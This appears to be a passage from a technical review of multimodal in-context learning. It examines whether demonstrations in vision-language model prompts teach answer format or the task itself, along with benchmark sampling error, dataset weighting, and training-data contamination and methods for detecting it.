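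Dogan and colleagues found no consistent advantage in choosing examples similar to the question over choosing them at random. They also report that adding written reasoning to the examples lowered every model's performance, but their results show that it slightly raised the average scores of ten models when they were given four similar examples. Scores with reasoning were usually lower with eight examples than with four.

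These results come from small models and may differ for larger ones, such as those Wang and colleagues tested. *UniICL* (2026), which covers both understanding and generating images, also reports that the effect of demonstrations varies greatly by task and often doesn't rise steadily as more are added.

Other recent suites replace solved examples with teaching material. *MMCL-Bench* (2026) contains 102 tasks in which a model must learn a rule, procedure or pattern from images and text, then apply it to a new image. Its developers removed tasks that a model could solve without the material, and current models struggled with the rest.

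CLBench-V is larger, with 3,443 items. Models have to follow subway maps, calculate a company's return on equity from its financial report, or predict a medical paper's findings from the sections before the results. The best of six models, InternVL3.5-30B-A3B, scored 28.5% overall. That is a low score for learning from supplied context, but it is weak evidence about prompting with solved examples because most of the tasks don't use them. Wei and colleagues also did not fine-tune any models on the tasks.

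### How large is the sampling error?

A benchmark score is an estimate from a limited number of questions. If a model's true accuracy is $p$ and a test has $n$ independent items, the standard error of its score is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At an accuracy of 50%, the standard error is 6.5 points for the 60 items of operator induction and 3.5 points for the 200 items of count induction. About 95% of scores fall within two standard errors of the true accuracy. Comparing two models or methods requires a larger margin because both scores vary. The table assumes that each method is tested on a separate sample of questions.

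| Test items | Example | Standard error at 50% | 95% margin for one score | 95% margin for a difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | The hardest visual questions in CLBench-V | 7.6 | ±15 | ±21 |
| 60 | Operator induction | 6.5 | ±13 | ±18 |
| 200 | Count induction | 3.5 | ±7 | ±10 |
| 250 | One type of task in the benchmark by Dogan and colleagues | 3.2 | ±6 | ±9 |
| 1,000 | (for comparison) | 1.6 | ±3 | ±4 |

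GPT-4V's 68-point gain far exceeds all of these margins, but it would be hard to show with any of the smaller tests that prompting comes within five points of fine-tuning.

Researchers can do better by giving both methods the same questions. The questions that both get right or both get wrong then cancel out. If prompting alone is right on $b$ questions and fine-tuning alone on $c$, the difference is $(b-c)/n$ and its standard error is

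$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose a benchmark has 60 questions, of which eight are answered correctly only with prompting and four only with fine-tuning. Prompting leads by 6.7 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.7, so the lead could easily be chance. On 200 questions with similar proportions, 27 and 13, the lead is 7.0 points with a standard error of 3.1, which is fairly good evidence of a real difference.

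Published error bars can omit this uncertainty. Zong and colleagues report the standard deviation over three random draws of demonstrations, which does not include chance in the choice of test questions. Without demonstrations, nothing varies between draws, so they report Idefics2's zero-shot score on operator induction as 36.67 ± 0.00, even though it is based on 60 questions.

Those 60 questions also provide less information than 60 unrelated ones. They combine each of 20 pairs of digits with three operations, so one hard-to-read digit can cause errors on all three questions about its pair. GPT-4V may have answered fewer than 60 questions, since its operator-induction scores are all multiples of two percent, which fits a test of 50 items but not one of 60.

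### What happens when one type of task is removed?

The share of fine-tuned records a model beats depends heavily on which benchmarks are included. Flamingo beat six of 15, but four of those wins were among the five video question-answering benchmarks. If DeepMind had left out those five, Flamingo would have beaten two of ten records (20%). If it had left out the four captioning benchmarks instead, Flamingo would have beaten five of 11 (45%).

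On CLBench-V, a newer example, Kimi-K2.6 has the best score on three of the 14 datasets, while InternVL3.5, the overall leader, has the best score on two. Kimi-K2.6's three are all sets of questions about subway maps, and it does not have the best score on any of the other 11 datasets.

The overall ranking is just as sensitive to how the datasets are weighted. Wei and colleagues weight each dataset by its number of items, and nearly a third of the items are MIRBench multiple-choice questions about scientific figures. InternVL3.5 scored 48.1% on these, while the other five models scored 9 to 16%. The table shows the overall scores without these questions and, separately, with all 14 datasets weighted equally.

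| Model | Published overall score | Without MIRBench | Equal weight for each dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-30B-A3B | 28.5% | 19.7% | 14.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 19.9% | 24.4% | 26.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 19.6% | 22.1% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.9% | 20.4% | 24.4% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 18.6% | 22.9% | 23.9% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite | 18.5% | 20.0% | 21.7% |

Removing one dataset moves InternVL3.5 from first place to last, though only just behind Doubao. With equal weights, it is clearly last, partly because it scored zero on the financial reports, which were too long for it. The other five models' low MIRBench scores also look odd, since guessing among four options would give 25%. Some of these models may have lost marks because the scoring program could not find an option letter in their answers.

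## Do the examples teach the task or only the form of the answer?

VL-ICL Bench shows that some models can pick up a rule from demonstrations when nothing else in the prompt supplies it. On ordinary questions about photos, a rise in score is harder to interpret, because one demonstration contains several kinds of information. Suppose a prompt shows a photo of a parrot, the question "How many legs does this animal have?" and the answer "{2}". A model could take any of four things from it:

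- the answer format, here a digit in curly brackets with no sentence around it
- the possible labels, here small whole numbers
- which known task to do, here counting the legs in the photo
- a new rule, if the answers followed one the model didn't know (such as twice the number of legs)

Fine-tuning can teach all four. If prompting supplies only the format and the labels, then when a prompted model matches a fine-tuned one, the benchmark probably rewards little else.

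Researchers first drew these distinctions for text models. *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Truly Perform Multimodal In-Context Learning?* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2022 study by Min and colleagues, who found that correct labels in the examples mattered less than expected. The examples helped more by showing the possible labels and the kind of text to expect.

Pan and colleagues (2023) distinguished task recognition, in which a model identifies from the examples a task it can already do, from task learning, in which it learns a new link between inputs and labels. *True Multimodal In-Context Learning Needs Attention to the Visual Context* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies this distinction to vision-language models and counts following the examples' answer style as part of task recognition. A claim that examples "only" help with recognition can therefore describe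 two very different benefits to a user. The examples may teach formatting, or they may lead the model to use a skill it would otherwise have left unused.

### Do models use the images in the examples?

Chen and colleagues (2023) changed one part of the prompt at a time and measured the effect. They tested OpenFlamingo and IDEFICS models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on three question-answering datasets and COCO captions.

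| Change to the prompt | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Remove the images from the demonstrations, or blank them out | Little or none |
| Remove the query's own image | Down by up to half on questions, and by nearly all on captions |
| Replace each answer with another answer to the same question | Slight drop |
| Replace each question with a random one | Large drop |
| Replace each answer with random English words | Close to zero |

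A replacement answer to the same question is usually wrong, but it still shows what kind of answer is expected. If a photo shows three books and the demonstration gives the answer as five, the demonstration still shows that the answer should be a number, which random words would not. The near-zero scores also suggest that the models imitated the random words, since a model that ignored its demonstrations would have scored about as well as it did without any.

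The design of these models may help explain the result. They follow Flamingo, in which text attends directly only to the image just before it, so the query can use earlier images only through the text of the demonstrations. When Chen and colleagues hid the demonstration images, the model's internal state in the last layer stayed about 90% similar. But they saw similar patterns in Qwen-VL, which has a different design, so the design can't be the whole explanation.

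The type of task makes a large difference, even within one model. In *What Makes Multimodal In-Context Learning Work?*, Baldassini, Shukor and colleagues (2024) ran similar tests on the 9-billion-parameter IDEFICS with 16 random demonstrations. In question answering, removing the demonstrations' images or replacing them with random ones lowered the score by only 1.2 to 1.5 points. Replacing the demonstrations' questions with random ones lowered it by 9.5 points, and the model then often answered "no", the most common answer in the dataset.

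In image classification, the demonstrations helped little without their images, raising accuracy by only 0.47 points over using no demonstrations. In captioning, the text of the demonstrations alone added 31 points, and the images added another 20. When the images didn't match their captions, the model produced the most common phrases in the dataset.

Baldassini and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models relies mainly on text, with little to no influence from images. That holds for question answering, but their classification and captioning results show that the model could use the images when the task required them. A label such as "beagle" is of little help without a picture of one, whereas a question and its answer show most of the form of the answer even without the image.

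### Voting and copying

Retrieved demonstrations resemble the query, so their answers are often close to the right one. A model could exploit this without learning anything about the task, simply by choosing the most common label among its demonstrations. Baldassini and colleagues compared IDEFICS with a rule that does exactly that:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{r} \sum_{i\,:\,y_i = r} e^{s_i}$$

Here $y_i$ is the label of demonstration $i$ and $s_i$ is its similarity to the query. Each demonstration adds weight to its own label, and more similar demonstrations add more. If two beagle demonstrations have similarities of 0.7 and 0.8 and one fox terrier demonstration has 0.9, the total weight is about 4.2 for beagle and 2.5 for fox terrier, so the prediction is beagle.

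On classification, the model did about as well as the vote and rarely better. When the researchers balanced the labels in the prompt, both got worse, which also suggests that the model relied on how often each label appeared. In Martvel and colleagues' study of wound photos, by contrast, the larger language models beat such a vote. In captioning and question answering, voting can't explain IDEFICS's performance, since the vote did worse than the model with random demonstrations.

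IDEFICS also copied from its demonstrations. With retrieved demonstrations, its output on VQAv2 exactly matched the last demonstration's answer about 12% of the time, excluding yes/no answers. For captions, the rate was 24% with four demonstrations and 4% with 32. With random demonstrations, exact copies were extremely rare. Some of the copied answers were probably correct, since the last demonstration was also the most similar to the query. To separate the effects of position and similarity, Baldassini and colleagues reversed the order, putting the most similar demonstration first. The model then copied the last demonstration less often than before, but still more often than the most similar one, so position mattered as well as similarity.

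They also chose demonstrations whose answers most closely matched the correct answer, and scores rose well above those with ordinary retrieval. This method can't be used in practice because it requires knowing the correct answer in advance. The answers in a prompt can therefore raise a model's score considerably even when the images and questions have little to do with the query.

### What happens when the examples come from another dataset?

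A model that has learned how to answer questions about photos should benefit from examples from a similar dataset. *Mimicking or Reasoning* tests this with OpenFlamingo and Idefics2 on TextVQA and OKVQA.

OpenFlamingo's accuracy rose steadily with more demonstrations from the same dataset as the query. With demonstrations from the other dataset, accuracy usually rose very little or not at all, and sometimes fell. Choosing demonstrations similar to the query worked better than choosing them at random when they came from the same dataset, but worse when they came from the other one. In one case, the model gave a correct two-word answer where the scoring rule expected one word. The researchers suggest that OpenFlamingo may have learned only formatting from the demonstrations.

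They then tested newer models, including several trained to reason in writing before answering. The table shows how often the best score with one, two, four or eight demonstrations from the same dataset beat the score with no demonstrations.

| Benchmark | How the researchers scored it | Models that improved | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA | Matching wording | 6 of 12 | 20.8 points |
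| OKVQA | Matching wording | 10 of 12 | 24.0 |
| A-OKVQA | Judged by a language model | 3 of 14 | 0.5 |
| ScienceQA | Judged by a language model | 6 of 14 | 1.7 |
| M³CoT (multi-step reasoning) | Judged by a language model | 6 of 14 | 3.3 |

Few-shot prompting failed to beat zero-shot prompting in 35 of the 66 comparisons, even though taking the best of four scores favours it. All the large gains were on benchmarks where the score depended on wording. This fits what Zong and colleagues found when they replaced exact match with judged match, although the benchmarks here also differ in subject and difficulty. The two largest gains came from Llama 3.2 Vision, which scored only 20.1% on OKVQA without demonstrations.

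The researchers wondered whether answers alone contain too little to learn from, so they added written reasoning to each demonstration. Models trained to reason did better with these demonstrations than with answer-only ones. With eight demonstrations, the added reasoning raised LLaVA-CoT's score on M³CoT from 42.3% to 51.0%. But the model scored 56.3% with no demonstrations, so the reasoning recovered only part of the accuracy it lost when shown answer-only demonstrations.

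Improving the reasoning in the demonstrations made little further difference. The researchers either dropped demonstrations whose generated reasoning had led to a wrong answer or rewrote the reasoning using the dataset's own explanations. In the two models they report in detail, no score moved by more than 2.5 points. A model that was learning a method from the examples should have benefited more from correct explanations than from faulty ones.

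With the newer models, demonstrations from another dataset were no longer consistently worse than those from the same dataset, and on ScienceQA and A-OKVQA they were sometimes better. Most few-shot scores were still below the zero-shot score.

### Does the model form the rule and then fail to apply it?

If models neglect the images in their demonstrations, they may be failing to take in the information or failing to use it. Chen and colleagues (2025) favour the second explanation. They added a few trainable numbers to a model's first layer, each of which strengthens or weakens one attention head's attention to one image. With four demonstrations, a query and 32 heads, that makes 160 numbers. They report that about 100 numbers improved performance by up to 10%. That few can hardly store a new visual skill, so the model must already have had most of what it needed.

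They also built a benchmark, TrueMICL, from tasks that a model can't solve without the demonstration images. In one task, each image shows a clock and the answer is the product of the two numbers the hands point to. A model can't infer this rule from the questions and answers without seeing the clocks.

*Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?* (Wang and Li, 2026) looks more closely at where in-context learning fails. In its main task, most of the coloured shapes look alike, but one has a different colour and another has a different shape. The demonstrations show which difference counts. Wang and Li presented each problem both as an image and as a sentence, so that only the kind of input changed. A model that spots both odd items but has to guess which one counts would be right half the time.

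| Model | Sentences, no demonstrations | Sentences, 4 | Images, no demonstrations | Images, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.8% | 88.4% | 45.2% | 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 50.0% | 80.5% | 43.6% | 76.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49.4% | 91.4% | 44.6% | 72.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 50.0% | 89.7% | 48.0% | 78.8% |

Wang and Li found that models performed worse with image demonstrations than with text, but four image demonstrations still added 18 to 33 points over none. All four models rose well above 50%, so they must have used the demonstrations to choose between colour and shape. In Pan and colleagues' terms, this is closer to recognition than to learning, because the models had already learned both concepts.

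Wang and Li divide learning from demonstrations into forming a task mapping and applying it. To form the mapping, the model has to connect each label in the demonstrations to the part of the image that justifies it, such as "gray" to the one gray shape. To apply it, the model has to use the same criterion on the query.

They measured both through attention. In the middle layers, the tokens of each demonstration's label put much of their attention on the correct odd item. This happened whether or not the model went on to answer the query correctly, which suggests that forming the mapping was usually not the problem. But at those layers, the position from which the model produces its answer barely attended to the demonstrations. It did so only in later layers, where the link between labels and objects had become diffuse, so on this account the model forms the mapping but uses it too late.

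Attention patterns alone can't establish causation, so Wang and Li also intervened. They first forced the model to spread its attention evenly over the image, and accuracy fell to between 0% and 52%. This is weak evidence about demonstrations, because the intervention would also stop a model from examining the query. Gemma-3-27B scored 0%, far below its zero-shot score, which suggests that the intervention broke something more basic than the use of demonstrations.

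Their other intervention tests the diagnosis more directly. They found the layer $\ell^*$ where the labels' attention was most concentrated and added that attention pattern to the query's own attention in later layers:

$$\tilde{a}_{\text{query}} = a_{\text{query}} + \lambda\, a_{\text{label}}^{(\ell^*)}$$

Here $a_{\text{query}}$ is the query's original attention to a demonstration image, $a_{\text{label}}^{(\ell^*)}$ is the pattern from that demonstration's label, and $\lambda$ sets the strength. If the model had formed the right rule and only failed to apply it, the intervention should have recovered a good part of the gap to text, which ranged from 4 to 25 points. Across four models and four tasks, no score rose by more than 1.2 points. Either the intervention is too crude to transfer the rule, or late use of the demonstrations explains only a small part of the gap.

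### The three-legged peacock

In their study of training priors, Wang and colleagues at Princeton (not the Wang who worked with Li) argue that demonstrations can do much more than teach a format. A training prior is an expectation from training that can override what an image shows. When shown a picture of a three-legged peacock and asked how many legs it has, a model often answers "2". It may be unable to count the legs, or it may recognise a peacock and give the usual number without counting.

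Demonstrations with other animals, such as a five-legged dog and a two-legged parrot, can help to tell these explanations apart. If the model then answers "3", it could count the legs all along. The researchers describe this as a shift between different ways of producing an answer:

$$p(A \mid q, D) = \sum_{s} p(A \mid q, s)\; p(s \mid q, D)$$

Here $q$ is the query, $D$ is the set of demonstrations, and $s$ is a way of answering, such as recalling what is typical or examining the image. The demonstrations change how much weight each way of answering gets.

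To illustrate this prediction with invented numbers, suppose a model names an animal's colour either by examining the image or by recalling the animal's usual colour. Examining the image gives the right answer 95% of the time, while recall is always right for ordinary animals and always wrong for recoloured ones. Without demonstrations, the model examines the image 70% of the time and otherwise relies on recall. With demonstrations, it always examines the image.

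| | Ordinary images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 100 = 96.5% | 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 0 = 66.5% |
| With demonstrations | 95% | 95% |

The question, the answer format and the possible labels are the same for both kinds of image, so a model that learned only these should improve about equally on both.

To test this, Wang and colleagues built 1,160 image questions, 510 of which use altered images. The tasks are to count an animal's legs, name its colour, name a traffic sign's shape, say which way an object faces, and say where one object is relative to another. They used Gemini to make both the altered and the ordinary images, so that artefacts from the generator could not distinguish the two groups. Two annotators labelled every image without knowing the intended answer, and an image stayed in the benchmark only if both chose that answer. This removed 426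 of the 936 candidate altered images.

Several controls rule out the shortcuts that the sceptical studies found. The labels are balanced, so a model gains nothing by choosing the most common one. The demonstrations mix ordinary and altered images, so always giving the unusual answer would fail. The instructions state the answer format even when there are no demonstrations.

With 16 demonstrations, the largest Qwen3-VL model (235 billion parameters) gained 27.2 points on altered images and 2.9 on ordinary ones. The 32-billion-parameter model gained 15.1 points on altered images and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones.

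The smaller room for improvement on ordinary images doesn't explain the difference. The 32-billion version started at about 87% on ordinary images, so it could still have gained 13 points. On altered images, its accuracy rose from about 61% to 76%, removing nearly two fifths of its errors. On colour, its accuracy rose from 70.0% to 96.7% on altered images and fell from 91.7% to 87.9% on ordinary ones, much like the invented example.

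The breakdown by task is less reliable because some of the published figures disagree. For example, the paper gives the gain for colour on altered images as both 26.7 and 15.3 points. Still, for both larger models, the gain was greater on altered images in all five tasks.

The evidence is weakest for the task of identifying which way an object faces. Objects in the altered images all face up or down, and those in the ordinary images all face some other way, so demonstrations might have helped only by making "up" and "down" seem like plausible answers. However, the instructions already listed both words, and the 8-billion-parameter model got worse on the altered images when given demonstrations.

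A further experiment reinforced the prior by placing a sentence such as "Dogs typically have 4 legs" before the query. This lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's zero-shot accuracy on counting from 33.0% to 28.9%. With 16 demonstrations, the model still reached 51.0%, compared with 53.7% without the sentence.

### What changes when the model sees the examples?

Wang and colleagues also looked for the shift inside the models. They used tools that translate a visual token's internal representation into words, and found tokens that stood for the prior ("peacock") and tokens that stood for the evidence ("leg"). They compared how much attention each kind received while the model produced its answer.

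Qwen3-VL uses 256 visual tokens for each image, so an average token gets 0.39% of the attention that goes to the image. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the share per token fell by 0.29 percentage points for prior tokens and rose by 0.12 points for evidence tokens after 16 demonstrations. Three other models changed in the same direction.

The researchers tested whether these tokens affect the answer by blocking the model from attending to some of them while it answered. The table shows the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL's accuracy on ordinary and altered images combined.

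| Condition | Counting legs | Colour | Sign shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 32.1% | 80.3% | 86.4% |
| No demonstrations, random tokens blocked | 28.2% | 83.8% | 79.2% |
| No demonstrations, prior tokens blocked | 46.3% | 95.3% | 92.6% |
| 16 demonstrations | 54.4% | 92.2% | 94.5% |
| 16 demonstrations, evidence tokens blocked | 24.3% | 68.2% | 73.8% |
| 16 demonstrations with blank images | 28.4% | 76.2% | 81.5% |

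Blocking the prior tokens raised accuracy without any demonstrations, and on colour it worked better than 16 demonstrations. So the model could often have given the right answer if "tiger" or "peacock" had not biased it toward a wrong one. This is good evidence that the prior causes many zero-shot errors, but weaker evidence that demonstrations help by countering the prior, since they could fix the same errors in a different way.

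Replacing the images in the demonstrations with blank ones left the questions, format and labels in place, but accuracy fell below the zero-shot level on all three tasks. The gain therefore depended on the demonstration images, which is the opposite of what Chen and colleagues found in 2023 for question answering.

### Where demonstrations stop helping

The smaller Qwen3-VL models gained less, and their gains were less concentrated on altered images. In a separate test on simple drawn shapes, where no prior interferes, Wang and colleagues gave the models 32 demonstrations with shuffled labels. The 235-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 81.1% with no demonstrations to 57.5%. The 2-billion-parameter model's accuracy barely changed, from 63.7% to 63.4%, which suggests that the labels had little effect on it. Min and colleagues' finding that correct labels matter less than expected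 may therefore still apply to small vision-language models but not to large ones.

Demonstrations also did not teach the model a skill it lacked. The researchers drew 450 images with 8 to 16 plain shapes, 50 for each number, and asked how many there were. The images had no familiar animals to mislead the model, so any difficulty had to come from counting itself. Sixteen demonstrations raised accuracy on some numbers but lowered it below the zero-shot level on others, including 10 and 15. With only 50 images per number, individual dips could be noise, but there was no consistent improvement. On the altered animals, too, demonstrations helped less when there were four or five legs to count.

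Wang and colleagues conclude that examples select a skill the model already has and don't reliably strengthen a weak one. This is task recognition in the more useful of its two senses. The result refutes the claim that models learn only a format from examples, but it doesn't support the claim that a few examples can replace training when a model can't do the task.

### Do the two groups of studies conflict?

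Much of the disagreement disappears when the results are sorted by task. Wang and colleagues also found that demonstrations added almost nothing on ordinary images. VQAv2 and ScienceQA mostly use such images, since a model's prior predictions usually match the photo, so the sceptical studies tested tasks on which the Princeton account predicts small gains.

The experiments that removed or blanked the demonstration images also differ mainly by task:

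| Study | Models | Task | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues (2023) | OpenFlamingo and IDEFICS, 3 to 9 billion weights | Question answering | Little or none |
| Baldassini and colleagues | IDEFICS, 9 billion | Question answering | Down by 1.2 to 1.5 points |
| Baldassini and colleagues | IDEFICS, 9 billion | Classification | Nearly the whole gain disappears |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-VL, 32 billion | Legs, colours and sign shapes | Down by 13 to 26 points |

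The two rows for Baldassini and colleagues come from the same model, so model size and age can't explain the difference between them. The studies still disagree about captioning, where Chen and colleagues found that the images hardly mattered and Baldassini and colleagues found that they added about 20 points.

Model size also matters. Within the Qwen3-VL family, only the larger versions showed the clear difference between altered and ordinary images, and in the experiments by Wang and Li, the gap between text and images was smaller in the larger model of each family. But size is not enough by itself, since in *Mimicking or Reasoning*, demonstrations changed the scores of the 72-billion-weight Qwen2.5-VL by less than half a point on each of three reasoning benchmarks. A large model gains little when the question already makes the task clear and the image agrees with the model's prior knowledge.

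The effect of the models' age is harder to separate from other differences between the studies. The studies from 2023 and 2024 used early open models on standard benchmarks, while the Princeton study used models from 2025 and 2026 on images designed to mislead them. Testing old and new models on both kinds of image would show how much of the improvement comes from better models.

### What each test can show

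When shuffled labels lower a score, the model must be using the pairing between images and labels. It may not have learned a new rule, though, because contradictory examples can also make a familiar task hard to recognise. If shuffling doesn't change the score, the model may have learned the format and labels or may have ignored the demonstrations. Comparing that score with the zero-shot score helps distinguish these cases. The two scores were nearly identical for the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, so it probably gained very little from the demonstrations.

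Results with demonstrations from another dataset are harder to interpret, because the answer format, the subject and the kind of question all change together. A gain would suggest that the model had learned something general, but a loss could come from any of these changes. In a more controlled test, Wang and colleagues kept the answer format the same and had the model count animal legs after demonstrations of counting plain shapes. Accuracy rose from 32.1% to 43.5%, about half the gain from demonstrations with animals. After demonstrations of naming traffic-sign shapes, it fell to 25.2%. The model had therefore picked up the task of counting from the examples and applied it to a different kind of picture.

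Altered images test whether a model examines a picture or recalls what is typical. If the examples help only on these images, the answer format and the set of labels can't easily explain the gain. But the gain doesn't show that the model learned a new skill, since the test works only when the model can already do what the question asks. A large gain on three-legged peacocks also implies little about VQAv2, where relying more on the picture and less on what is typical would change few answers. Testing whether models can learn a new rule requires tasks such as the clock problem or those with invented names and hidden operators.

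### Would fine-tuned models pass the same tests?

Fine-tuned models can also learn a format or rely on a prior. Training on ordinary photos rewards a model equally whether it counts a peacock's legs or relies on the prior that peacocks have two, so a fine-tuned model might do no better on altered images than a prompted one. Training on a balanced mix of ordinary and altered images would probably help more. Wang and colleagues did not fine-tune any models, so their study doesn't test either prediction.

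Chen and colleagues (2025) compared their method, which trains only 160 weights, with LoRA fine-tuning restricted to about as many. Ordinary LoRA trains millions, so the comparison provides little evidence of what fine-tuning can do on tasks that depend on the demonstration images.

Training Qwen2.5-VL on one set of satellite and aerial images raised its accuracy on that benchmark but not on part of a similar one. This resembles the failure of demonstrations to help across datasets, and it suggests that fine-tuning can also teach a model mostly about one benchmark. But fine-tuning beat prompting for some of the text models on Mosbach and colleagues' items designed to catch shortcuts, so a fine-tuned model does not always depend more on shortcuts than a prompted one.

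## Had the models already been trained on the tasks?

If demonstrations mostly help a model use a skill it already has, it matters where that skill came from. The model may have picked it up from ordinary web pages, or from the benchmark's own training examples, in which case the "prompted" score is partly a fine-tuned one. Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's items, or of close relatives of its task, in a model's training data. It takes three forms:

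- The training data contain the test items themselves. The model can recall an answer without working it out, so its score overstates how well it would do on new questions.
- The training data contain the benchmark's training split. No test answer has leaked, but the model has learned the benchmark's usual subjects, common answers and preferred wording.
- The training data contain other datasets with the same task format, such as a different set of short-answer questions about photos. The model has practised the skill and the general style of answer, though not this benchmark's peculiarities.

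Training on a benchmark's training split blurs the line between the two methods. Fine-tuning minimises the loss on the benchmark's examples. A developer who mixes those examples into general training minimises the same loss as one term of a larger sum:

$$L_{\text{total}}(\theta) = L_{\text{general}}(\theta) + w\,L_{\text{benchmark}}(\theta)$$

Here $w$ is the weight that the benchmark's examples get. A user who later puts 16 demonstrations in the prompt is using weights that thousands of similar examples have already shaped. With invented numbers, the effect could look like this:

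| | Zero-shot | 16 demonstrations | Fine-tuned on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that never trained on the benchmark | 50% | 62% | 80% |
| Same model, with the training split in its general training | 76% | 77% | 81% |

Prompting trails fine-tuning by 18 points in the first row and by four in the second. A paper that tested only the second model could report that prompting nearly matches fine-tuning, although the demonstrations added just one point.

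### What Flamingo's developers checked

Flamingo largely meets this standard, because Alayrac and colleagues trained it only on web data, none of it annotated by people for machine learning. That data could still include benchmark items by accident, so they used an image encoder to find near-duplicates. They removed images from their captioned data that matched ImageNet, COCO, OKVQA, VQAv2, Flickr30K or VisDial, including those benchmarks' training splits.

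They did not do this for VizWiz, HatefulMemes or TextVQA, which they tested only after training the model. They argued that the images were unlikely to be in web data, since VizWiz photos come from a mobile app and researchers made the memes themselves. The argument is weaker for TextVQA, whose photos come from OpenImages, a collection of web photos. But Flamingo's few-shot scores fell short of the record on all three benchmarks, so leaked images from them can't explain any result where it beat the record.

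The developers checked the 185 million images from the web pages for duplicates of validation and test images from the six benchmarks, but did not filter them. They found 1,314 possible duplicates, 125 of them exact. ImageNet's validation set alone has 50,000 images, so these duplicates can hardly have changed the scores much.

The evidence is weaker for video. The developers did not check their 27 million training videos, reasoning that none came from YouTube or Flickr, the sources of the video benchmarks they had taken from the internet. However, another passage in the same appendix says that they did remove duplicates from the video data. The argument about sources matters because four of Flamingo's six wins were on video benchmarks. The image checks would also miss any benchmark questions and answers that Flamingo's language model, Chinchilla, had been trained on as text.

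### What recent open models train on

Many later developers deliberately train on benchmark data. *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues, 2026) describes an open model from Zyphra. To improve its benchmark scores, the developers added VQAv2, OKVQA, TextVQA, AI2D (science diagrams), ChartQA and DocVQA (scanned documents) to its training data. Flamingo's developers tested their model on the first three. A zero-shot score for ZAYA1-VL on VQAv2 is therefore more comparable to Flamingo's fine-tuned score than to its few-shot score.

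Training on the tasks is common practice. *Molmo2* (Clark, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists 32 image question-answering datasets and 32 for video, with about 2.4 million training examples for each group. Some are new, but many are existing academic datasets. The developers used the video questions less often because scores on video benchmarks levelled off quickly.

*FineVision* (Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues, 2025) describes an open training collection from Hugging Face that combines more than 200 public sources into 24 million samples. The collection includes data from VQAv2, ChartQA and AI2D, and its developers also use ChartQA and AI2D to evaluate the models they train on it. They searched for copies of images from 66 benchmark test sets and found matches for 1.02% of the collection's images (about 176,000) and for 2.15 to 3.05% of the images in three older collections.

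To measure the effect, Wiedmann and colleagues trained a small model on each collection with and without the matching images. Removing these images lowered the average score on 11 benchmarks by 1.6 points for FineVision and by 2.7 to 3.7 points for the older collections. These drops don't include the effect of the benchmarks' training splits, most of which stayed in the data. The public version of FineVision still contains the matching images because the developers did not consider similarity alone proof of contamination.

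Other estimates of overlap are much higher. *Dynamic Multimodal Evaluation with Flexible Complexity by Vision-Language Bootstrapping* (2024) compared three popular benchmarks with three training collections and found that up to 84% of a benchmark's images had a match in the training data, or up to 33% when the text had to match too. These are percentages of the benchmark, while the FineVision figures are percentages of the training data. The higher estimates also rely on an encoder that measures how similar the content is, so two different photos of the same kind of scene may count as a match.

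One reason demonstrations add so little to recent instruction-tuned models on common benchmarks may be that the models have already learned the form of the answer from training on benchmark data.

### Detecting leaked test items

When developers do not publish their training data, other researchers can test only the finished model. One approach is to change the test items slightly and see whether the score drops. In *Both Text and Images Leaked!*, Song, Lai and colleagues (2024) moved the correct answer in multiple-choice questions to a different position. For captions, they hid some words and had the model fill them in, first in the original caption and then in a version translated into Chinese and back.

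To see what contamination looks like, they trained versions of LLaVA-1.5 with and without items from ScienceQA and tested them on its test set:

| Added to the training data | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, options reordered |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.4% | 61.5% |
| 2,000 training questions | 64.3% | 63.8% |
| 1,340 test questions | 69.4–71.5% | 66.9–68.1% |

Training on the test questions raised scores by eight to ten points, and reordering the answer options revealed this contamination. Training on 2,000 questions from the training split raised scores by about three points, but reordering the options then lowered them by only 0.5. Reordering is therefore less sensitive to training on the training split, which developers do openly.

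Song and colleagues then tested 12 existing models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed the clearest sign of contamination. Reordering lowered its accuracy by 5.3 points on ScienceQA training questions and 2.4 on test questions. By the earlier formula for paired questions, the standard errors are about 1.1 and 1.3 points, so only the drop on the training questions is clearly more than chance. On another benchmark, MMStar, reordering raised most models' scores, in one case by 5.2 points. Memorisation can't explain an increase, so something else, such as a preference for certain answer positions, can change scores by as much as the suspected contamination.

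Changing the image gives a stronger test. In *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations* (Park, Cai and colleagues, 2025), the researchers made new versions of test items in four steps:

1. They picked one of the wrong options at random to be the new correct answer.
2. GPT-4o wrote a detailed description of an image in which that answer would be right.
3. An image generator drew the scene, following the outlines of the original photo. For example, a speed limit sign might now read 45 instead of 35.
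4. People removed any item whose new image did not clearly support the new answer.

A model that reads the sign should get both versions right, while one that has memorised the original answer should fail on the new version. The researchers tested this by deliberately training two models on MMStar's test items:

| Model | Original images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, not trained on the test | 62.0% | 78.2% |
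| Qwen2-VL-7B, after three passes over the test | 99.0% | 56.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, not trained on the test | 37.8% | 69.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, after three passes with LoRA | 54.3% | 38.2% |

The clean models scored higher on the altered images than on the originals, while the contaminated models scored much lower. Reordering the answer options would not have revealed the contamination in Qwen2-VL. When the model had to choose the right answer in every rotation of the options, the contaminated version lost 6.3 points and the clean version lost 6.1.

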